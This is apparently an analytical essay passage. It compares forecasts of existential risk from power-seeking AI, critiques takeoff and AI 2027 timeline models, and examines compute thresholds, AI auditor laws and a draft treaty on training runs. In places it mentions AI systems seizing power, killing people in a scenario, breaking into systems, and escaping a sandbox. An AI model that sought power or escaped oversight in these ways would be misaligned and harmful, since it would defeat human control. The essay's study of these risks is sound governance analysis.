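| Premise | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
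| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 77% | 75% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder | 40% | 75% | 0.1% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 44% | 0.00002% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 65% | 0.00002% | 1% |

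The superforecasters gave the first three premises a combined probability of 42 per cent, compared with Carlsmith's 21 per cent, but their combined probability for the last three was about fifty times lower than his. They thought it fairly likely that companies would have dangerous systems they wanted to deploy, but very unlikely that humanity would fail to stop those systems. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had disagreed over much the same question of whether humanity would stop such systems.

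Some of their numbers are hard to reconcile. They gave an 80 per cent chance that the systems Carlsmith describes would exist by 2070, but only a 40 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence would. The definitions differ, though probably not by enough to explain a gap that size. Their 40 per cent on the last premise, which concerns how bad it would be for humanity to lose power permanently, is mostly an ethical judgment, for which a forecasting record is of little use.

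Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little in response to the forecasters' low numbers. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, he wasn't sure how far to trust their record on distant questions, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. The last reason is fair, but he admits that he would have become more confident if their numbers had been high, so by his own reasoning low numbers should count against his view.

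### The multiple-stage objection

Both Kokotajlo and the superforecasters gave overall estimates well above the product of their six answers. One possible explanation is what Yudkowsky and Soares call the multiple-stage fallacy. They argue that dividing an event into many steps and multiplying their probabilities tends to produce too low an estimate.

One reason is that people don't fully take in the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose alignment is either hard or easy, with equal probability, and that a disaster takes three failures. Each failure has a 90 per cent chance if alignment is hard and a 10 per cent chance if it is easy. Taken alone, each has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying these gives 12.5 per cent. But the true chance of all three is

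0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365

because the first failure is evidence that alignment is hard. Someone who conditioned properly would write 50, 82 and 89 per cent. Few people would put the third number so high without doing the algebra.

People also dislike giving extreme probabilities, so each added premise tends to lower the total. And the conclusion can be true even when a premise is false, for example if someone builds a dangerous system out of curiosity, with no strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts this last point and calls his figure a lower bound, though he would add only a percentage point or two.

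The estimate also depends on which outcome is broken down into conditions that must all be met, and both pessimists and optimists can choose the one that gives the answer they want. Soares would rather list what has to go right for humanity to survive. If five things must all go right and each has an 80 per cent chance, humanity's chance of survival is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent.

Carlsmith replies that an argument still depends on several things even if you don't list them. He makes the point in the report and again in comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He also tried a version with three premises, 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20, which again gives about 5 per cent. This is a weak check, because he was trying to make his numbers consistent and was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. Randomly assigning different people to the short and long versions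 would have been a better check.

The reply seems right about the practice of estimating each premise separately, but less convincing about the number this produces. Readers can see that Carlsmith and Thorstad differ by a factor of 400 on the third premise, which two overall guesses would not have shown. But any bias in the premise estimates carries over into their product, and the superforecasters' direct answer was five times the product of their own estimates.

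### Davidson's model of takeoff

The speed of AI progress affects several of Carlsmith's premises, because a slow takeoff would give governments and companies more time to correct mistakes. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, with tasks weighted by what people earned for them in 2020.

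He treats this as a distance to cover at a certain speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train the second kind of AI than the first. Effective compute is

quality of algorithms × operations per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

so its growth rate is roughly the sum of the three growth rates. Davidson's best guess for the distance is a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude. If human investment alone adds about half an order of magnitude a year, the crossing takes eight years.

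But AI would be doing part of the research by then. Davidson borrowed an equation from growth economics to estimate the effect. If AI does half of all tasks, people can spend all their time on the other half, which doubles output. If AI then does far more of its half than people ever did, output rises further, but the human half holds it back. With a share x automated, output rises by a factor between

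1 ÷ (1 − x) and 1 ÷ (1 − x)³

which for half the tasks means between 2 and 8, and for three-quarters between 4 and 64. The exponent 3 comes from his guess at how well plentiful work on one task can make up for scarce work on another. With an exponent of 2, the upper figure for three-quarters would be 16.

Davidson then ran the full model many times with different inputs. In the median run, takeoff lasted about three years, and in 80 per cent of runs it lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years. His own range, which allows for what the model leaves out, was 0.3 to 20 years.

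Economists supplied the equation, and Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations, according to its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The weakest input is Davidson's estimate of the distance. Some of his evidence comes from language models, but some comes from human brains, where data suggest that a 10 per cent larger brain goes with about five more IQ points. He extended this to a brain ten times as large, which would gain 120 points, and used that as a rough measure of the distance. He called the extrapolation heroic. Economists would have criticised an econophysicist for extending a pattern so far beyond the data, though Davidson gave the result limited weight and was open about what he was doing.

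*Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* raises problems with measuring economic growth and notes that the model ignores the supply of chips from Taiwan. A discussion there also shows that, with the same assumption about how much researchers get in one another's way, the model reaches full automation in 2027 on aggressive settings and in 2040 on Davidson's best guesses.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might develop, along with the forecasting models behind it. In the story, a company has AI that outperforms its best programmers by March 2027, uses it to speed up research, and has superintelligence by about the end of the year. In one of the two endings, AI kills nearly everyone. Kokotajlo's own median forecast for human-level AI had already moved later, to 2028, when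 the story was published.

Two months later titotal, a physicist who writes under that pseudonym, took the timelines model apart. One of its methods extended METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time. In one version, which the authors gave substantial weight, each doubling of the horizon took 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes five months, then all the doublings that will ever happen take

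5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

so the horizon becomes infinite in just over four years, wherever it starts. This is how long it takes to reach tasks that occupy a person for a working year of 2,000 hours:

| Horizon today | Doubling every 5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 55 months | 34 months |
| 1 minute | 84 months | 42 months |
| 1 second | 114 months | 45 months |

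On the accelerating curve, an AI that can only do one-second tasks today would reach the forecast milestone less than a year after one that can do an hour's work, so evidence about how good AI already is hardly affects the forecast. Titotal also showed that the model's curve fitted past data poorly and that a graph the authors had circulated did not come from the model.

Titotal needed mathematics and patience to make these objections, but very little knowledge of AI. Whether the horizon should accelerate is another question. The authors argued that later doublings should be easier, because someone who can carry out a one-month project needs few new skills to carry out a two-month one. They may be right. METR's horizons have grown faster since about 2024, which fits the authors' view but would also fit a one-time change to a faster steady rate.

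The authors accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, and at the end of 2025 they replaced it with a new one that gave later dates. They also compared their predictions with events, and first judged that AI was advancing at about 65 per cent of the pace in their story, then raised this to about 75 per cent. The story takes 23 months to reach its superhuman programmer. At 65 per cent of the pace it would take 35 months, until March 2028, and at 75 per cent it would take 31 months, until November 2027. These estimates are rough because the story speeds up as it goes along, and the authors chose the measures and scored the results themselves. Still, few people who publish dramatic forecasts report within a year that events are moving more slowly than they predicted.

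### Were the analysts ahead of the specialists?

Cotra based the model in her 2020 report on the claim, unusual at the time, that building larger computers would take AI most of the way to human ability. AI has so far improved much as that claim implies. Anyone who took the report seriously had several years' warning of the spending on data centres that followed.

Her forecast was less far ahead of other researchers' than people remember. Machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2022 gave an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by about 2060, only a few years after her date of 2053. The clearest difference is how soon she revised her forecast. She knew from her model which numbers to watch, and she had cut thirteen years from her forecast before ChatGPT appeared.

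A less flattering explanation is that these analysts belonged to a group of friends and colleagues who had long expected powerful AI and happened to be right about the direction. Carlsmith says the people he discusses these questions with most are heavily selected for being worried about them. He thanks Cotra and Davidson in his acknowledgements. Davidson thanks Carlsmith and Cotra, along with five of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers, two of whom went on to write *AI 2027*. Agreement among these reports is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

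A group like this can also settle on a respectable answer in advance. Cotra made many judgment calls, and if she had put in the right figure for algorithms and got 2033, she might have looked harder for a reason to change something else. Nobody can test that now, but some evidence counts against a strong version of the charge. A contributor to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, who knew the foundation at the time, agrees that around 2020 it leaned towards a median of about 30 years and a 10 per cent chance of ruin. But he recalls that only Cotra's report gave that timeline, while another gave a much longer one and Davidson's a much shorter one. Carlsmith's reviewers also disagreed openly.

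Both explanations are probably partly true. The analysts deserve credit for asking the question early and in a form that let others correct them. That is a reason to read their next model, but not much of a reason to accept its conclusion, because the one major component that others have checked against data was wrong by a wide margin.

### Which forecasts can be scored

Researchers can already score forecasts of inputs such as spending, chip prices, algorithmic progress and the length of tasks AI can do. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and chip prices but badly wrong on algorithms. *AI 2027* makes predictions for particular months, so anyone can check its near-term claims without relying on the authors' own grading.

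Davidson's main result, his three-year estimate, can't be scored yet because nobody has measured what share of the world's cognitive tasks AI could readily do. One of his smaller claims has the same problem. He wrote that AI trained with 300 times the effective compute of the largest model of early 2023 would still not be able to readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks. At 10.7-fold growth a year, developers reached that much compute around the middle of 2025, but the claim still can't be checked. In his full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson admits that most of his quantities are not straightforward to measure today.

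Carlsmith's first two premises may soon be settled. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 could plan, and companies plainly want to build more capable ones, though people still dispute whether such systems outperform the best humans at hacking. Suppose both premises turn out to be true. On Carlsmith's original numbers, the probability of catastrophe would then be

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.099

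or about 10 per cent, and the product of the superforecasters' remaining answers would be 0.3 per cent. The ratio between them would have grown from about 25 to about 34, because the superforecasters had already put more weight on those two premises. The evidence that arrives first would leave their main disagreement, over whether people would stop a dangerous system in time, where it was in 2023.

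## Compute thresholds and auditor rules: the competences an AI governance proposal needs

To stop a dangerous AI system in time, governments first have to decide which systems to examine. The EU's AI Act and the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois all start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Developers above a set threshold take on extra duties. Although this rule is simple to state, judging all of it requires expertise in more than one field.

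### Counting to 10²⁵

Training compute is roughly

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and a token is a word or a piece of one. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, is below it:

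6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

A model with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, is above it:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) = 3.8 × 10²⁵

Meta released models of about these sizes in 2024. Both fall short of the 10²⁶ threshold that the three US states use.

Anyone can do the multiplication, but choosing the inputs takes some knowledge of machine learning. In many recent models, each token passes through only part of the network, so only the parameters in that part should be counted. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. The right answer is 6 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU's threshold. A lawyer who used all 1 trillion parameters would get 1.2 × 10²⁶ and wrongly conclude that the model was above all four thresholds.

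In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and the developer rewards the attempts that succeed. Generating the attempts takes two operations per parameter for each token, even if the developer throws most of them away. If the 70-billion-parameter model generated 30 trillion tokens of attempts, that would add 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations and bring its total to 1.05 × 10²⁵. Whether that exceeds the EU's threshold depends on which operations the law counts. The AI Act's preamble includes fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and the generation of synthetic training data. The Illinois law names reinforcement learning, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for its clients.

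So even a simple threshold depends on several kinds of knowledge:

| Step | What somebody has to know | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Choose compute as the measure | Whether models with more of it are more dangerous | Machine learning |
| Count it | Which operations to include, and whether the developer's records are accurate | Measurement |
| Assign the duty | Who is responsible when one company trains a model and another modifies it | Law |
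| Choose the number | Who can afford to cross it, now and in a few years | Industrial economics |
| Run the scheme | How many models officials can examine | Public administration |

The cost of reaching a compute threshold can change quickly. Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP then takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs $14 million, and reaching 10²⁶ costs $140 million. If the price of computation falls by 30 per cent a year, crossing the EU's threshold will cost under $5 million in three years, and many more companies will be able to afford it. The three states reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This protects small firms, but it also exempts a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing.

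*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10²⁶, with the number growing faster each year. An agency that can properly examine only ten models a year would have to ignore most of them or examine them badly.

### Whether compute tracks danger

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They consider training compute the best tool now available for identifying models that might be risky, because it is related to what models can do and is easy to measure. They want a threshold to trigger further scrutiny but don't think it is enough by itself, and they want tests of a model's abilities to supplement it.

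Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, thinks the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for fixed thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". It also lists ways to keep a capable model below a threshold. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which takes much less compute, or fine-tune an existing model, typically with less than 1 per cent of the original compute.

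Reasoning at run time is a more basic problem, because none of it counts as training. If a model solves a type of problem in 10 per cent of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 per cent. As in InnoCentive's contests, repeated attempts help only if someone or something can recognise the right answer, but a program that tries to break into a computer can usually detect when it has succeeded.

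*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) concludes that run-time reasoning threatens the whole approach of setting thresholds by training compute. It adds, however, that an older model given 100,000 times as much run-time compute might not be able to use most of it. Adding run-time compute to the threshold would be awkward, because the total would then depend on how each customer used the model. A lawyer might miss this difficulty, and an engineer might not understand why regulators want a number they can check before anyone uses the model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says laws rely on training compute mainly because it makes models easy to identify in advance.

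How much these faults matter depends on what happens to a developer above the threshold. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes rules that forbid a company to release a model from rules that make it register or report. If a registration or reporting rule catches a harmless model, its developer does unnecessary paperwork. That is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch too much, but not to the problem of dangerous models that stay below them. Hooker's criticism therefore seems right about a threshold used to decide which models are safe, and much weaker against one used to decide which developers to question first.

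How easily officials can change the threshold also matters. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model because of its abilities or number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. California put its threshold in the statute. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates each year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. New York's statute contains the same threshold as California's, so changing it would also normally take a new law. The European method is faster but gives more power to unelected officials.

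### Who may audit a developer

Once a law specifies which developers it covers, someone has to check whether they comply. In 2026, US lawmakers began to define who can do the checking.

Illinois acted first, with SB 315. The state's House passed the bill 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in July. From 2028, developers above both the compute and the revenue thresholds must pay an independent third party for an annual audit. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents, but it can forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's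 premises.

Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. The firm suggests that companies that already audit cybersecurity might learn the other skills they need by 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a guide from another law firm, Skadden, adds that audits must follow generally accepted auditing standards. Accountants developed the standards of that name for auditing company accounts. Those standards cover how to gather evidence and stay independent, but not how to judge whether a test would reveal that a model can escape from its sandbox.

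Law firms differ on what the auditor has to check. DLA Piper (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the section on safety frameworks, while Latham & Watkins and Skadden describe one that covers the whole Act. On either reading, much of the work is checking whether a developer did what its own framework promised, so a developer that promised little could pass easily. Auditors need knowledge of AI to recognize a weak framework. Without it, they could check the paperwork and miss the hazard, as the reviewers of the Nimrod's safety case did.

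California enacted two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the AI controls needed to comply with state law must register first. An applicant lists any certifications it holds, describes its services in up to 500 words, and explains the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The auditor must make sure that the people on each job "collectively" have the necessary knowledge and skills, but the law doesn't set an exam or a minimum amount of experience.

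That is sensible for a question that spans several fields, since a team can include a machine-learning engineer, a lawyer and an accountant. But the auditor decides whether its own team is good enough, and the state investigates only if someone complains.

The law is stricter about independence. Auditors can't assess their own work, and they can't assign anyone who was responsible at the developer for the subject of the audit within the past 12 months. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. The final text only forbids them to seek or accept one during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work there later still has a reason to be lenient.

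Unlike other auditors, a licensed accountant or accountancy firm satisfies the rules on competence and independence by following its profession's standards. Those standards also require competence, so a careful firm would hire AI experts or turn the work down. But if somebody complains, the Board of Accountancy investigates, and its members don't have to know anything about AI. The legislature has in effect assumed that skill at auditing carries over to AI. That is plausible for checking whether a company kept the records it promised to keep, but much less plausible for judging whether its tests were hard enough.

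The second law, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), covers a higher grade of auditor, the "independent verification organisation", which must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. A state agency has to write the criteria for this status by 2028. It must consider whether an applicant employs people with "sufficient technical expertise", which the law doesn't define. The agency also has to hold working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It may consult auditors, academics and consumer groups, but doesn't have to include them in the working groups.

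Developers don't have to use these organisations. The original bill would have given a developer a defence against lawsuits if one of them had certified its model, and a later draft would have made courts presume that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. This change was probably wise, because a certificate shouldn't protect a company before anyone knows whether the people who issue it are competent.

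### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary one-page accord with President Trump. It has four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the commitment to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the controls work as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method. The companies are to develop standards among themselves.

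| | Is an audit compulsory? | What the auditor must know | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | "Demonstrated competence", including access to frontier-safety experts | How to demonstrate it |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | Whatever the team collectively needs for the job | Who checks before a complaint |
| California SB 813 | No | "Sufficient technical expertise" | Nearly all the criteria, due by 2028 |
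| White House accord | No, but the signatories promised one | Nothing specified | Qualifications, methods and the meaning of "independent" |

The timing is also awkward, because Illinois will require its first audits from the day California's criteria are due, a year before California's registry has to open. The companies that signed the accord are moving sooner, having agreed on 3 December 2026 to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum standards for their internal controls, so they may choose their auditors before deciding what the auditors will check.

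Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, though she runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from a rule that auditors need accreditation. One answer would be to give applicants the records of an imaginary developer containing 20 planted faults, some in the paperwork and some in the design of the tests, and publish how many each applicant found. Neither Californian law requires such a test, though the agency could include one in its criteria.

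### A treaty on large training runs

National laws leave developers in other countries free to continue. In November 2025, researchers at MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². Clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in registered facilities. These rules would prohibit training another model like the one with 70 billion parameters.

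The limits on cluster size and training compute are fairly consistent, since a cluster of 16 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But a government that secretly linked 100 such clusters could reach that total in 18 days if the connections were fast enough, so inspectors also have to know where the world's chips are.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker examines how states have verified nuclear arms control agreements. He concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI treaty could be reduced to levels that nuclear inspectors have managed before. That preparation would include developing ways to check what chips are doing without exposing secrets, at an acceptable price. He also recommends setting up an incomplete inspection system early,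 with powers that governments could extend quickly if they decided they wanted a treaty.

Nuclear experience is most useful on the institutional side. Rival governments have agreed in advance what inspectors may see, how many visits they can make and what happens when they find something odd. They have also learnt from failures such as the one in Iraq, where inspectors regularly visited declared nuclear sites before 1991 while the government ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. The International Atomic Energy Agency later sought wider powers to look for undeclared activity. An engineer who designed a perfect monitor for registered data centres could easily repeat the mistake by overlooking unregistered ones.

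The comparison between chips and nuclear material has some basis. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which has an appendix on compute and uranium, names four features that make compute easier to govern: it is detectable, excludable (governments can deny people access to it), quantifiable, and produced by a concentrated supply chain. But chips differ from warheads in ways that matter to an inspector:

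- A warhead has one purpose, whereas the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. Counting chips isn't enough, because inspectors have to know what the chips computed.
- Nuclear material gives off radiation, but a finished model is a file that someone can copy and send abroad in hours.
- The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is fairly stable, while the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as they have recently, then in three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today.

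MIRI's draft addresses the last problem by also restricting some AI research. Inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips, so this restriction is probably the hardest part to verify.

Small errors in counting chips would also matter. Suppose the world has 10 million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 99.9 per cent of them. The 10,000 missing chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. A nuclear inspector would recognise at once that missing material is a problem, but she would need a chip engineer to tell her how much computing 10,000 chips can do.

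### How much authority engineers should have

People who want engineers to lead on AI policy can point to the Clipper chip. In 1993 the US government proposed a chip that would encrypt telephone calls but let the police decode them with stored keys. Each call carried a field that the police could use to find the right key, and a 16-bit checksum was supposed to stop users from faking that field. The computer scientist Matt Blaze showed in 1994 that a user could try random fields until one passed, which would take 65,536 attempts on average, or less than an hour. Nobody could have found this flaw through skill in law or diplomacy alone. A treaty that relied on chips to report their own use could fail in the same way if nobody had tried to fool the chips.

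Others think engineers pay too little attention to enforcement, incentives and legitimacy. In 1946 Robert Oppenheimer and other advisers to the US government, who understood the technology as well as anyone, proposed that an international authority should own and run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. The Soviet Union rejected the version the United States presented to the United Nations, partly because it would have had to accept controls before the Americans gave up their bombs.

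Enforcement is a problem for the state laws too. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $36.5 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million every 43 minutes. If complying would delay a profitable model by a week, the fine alone wouldn't persuade the company to comply, although bad publicity might. Competition law can also obstruct agreements on safety standards, which an engineer who thinks such agreements are obviously good might not expect. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the accord's plan for regular meetings between rival companies may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

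Both sides are right about different claims. "Inspectors can tell a training run from ordinary use without seeing a company's secrets" is a claim about feasibility. Chip designers and security engineers can test it by building the monitor and paying others to try to defeat it. "The treaty would prevent dangerous AI" is a claim about effectiveness. It depends on what developers will be able to do with 10²⁴ FLOP in ten years, which is a machine learning question, but also on whether governments would cheat and how others would respond. MIRI's researchers believe their draft treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, and they acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist. They have relevant expertise for much of the first judgment. The lack of political will is obvious to anyone, but saying how that might change takes knowledge of politics.

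Whether the treaty is desirable is a separate question. Suppose two people agree that it would cut the chance of a catastrophe this century from 5 to 4 per cent and delay some medical discoveries by ten years. One supports it because she puts the survival of future generations first, and the other opposes it because people who are ill now would die waiting. An engineer could show them that the delay would be shorter than they think, and a diplomat could show them that the treaty would reduce the risk by less. If neither correction changes their minds, their disagreement is about values, and knowing how chips work doesn't qualify anyone to settle it.
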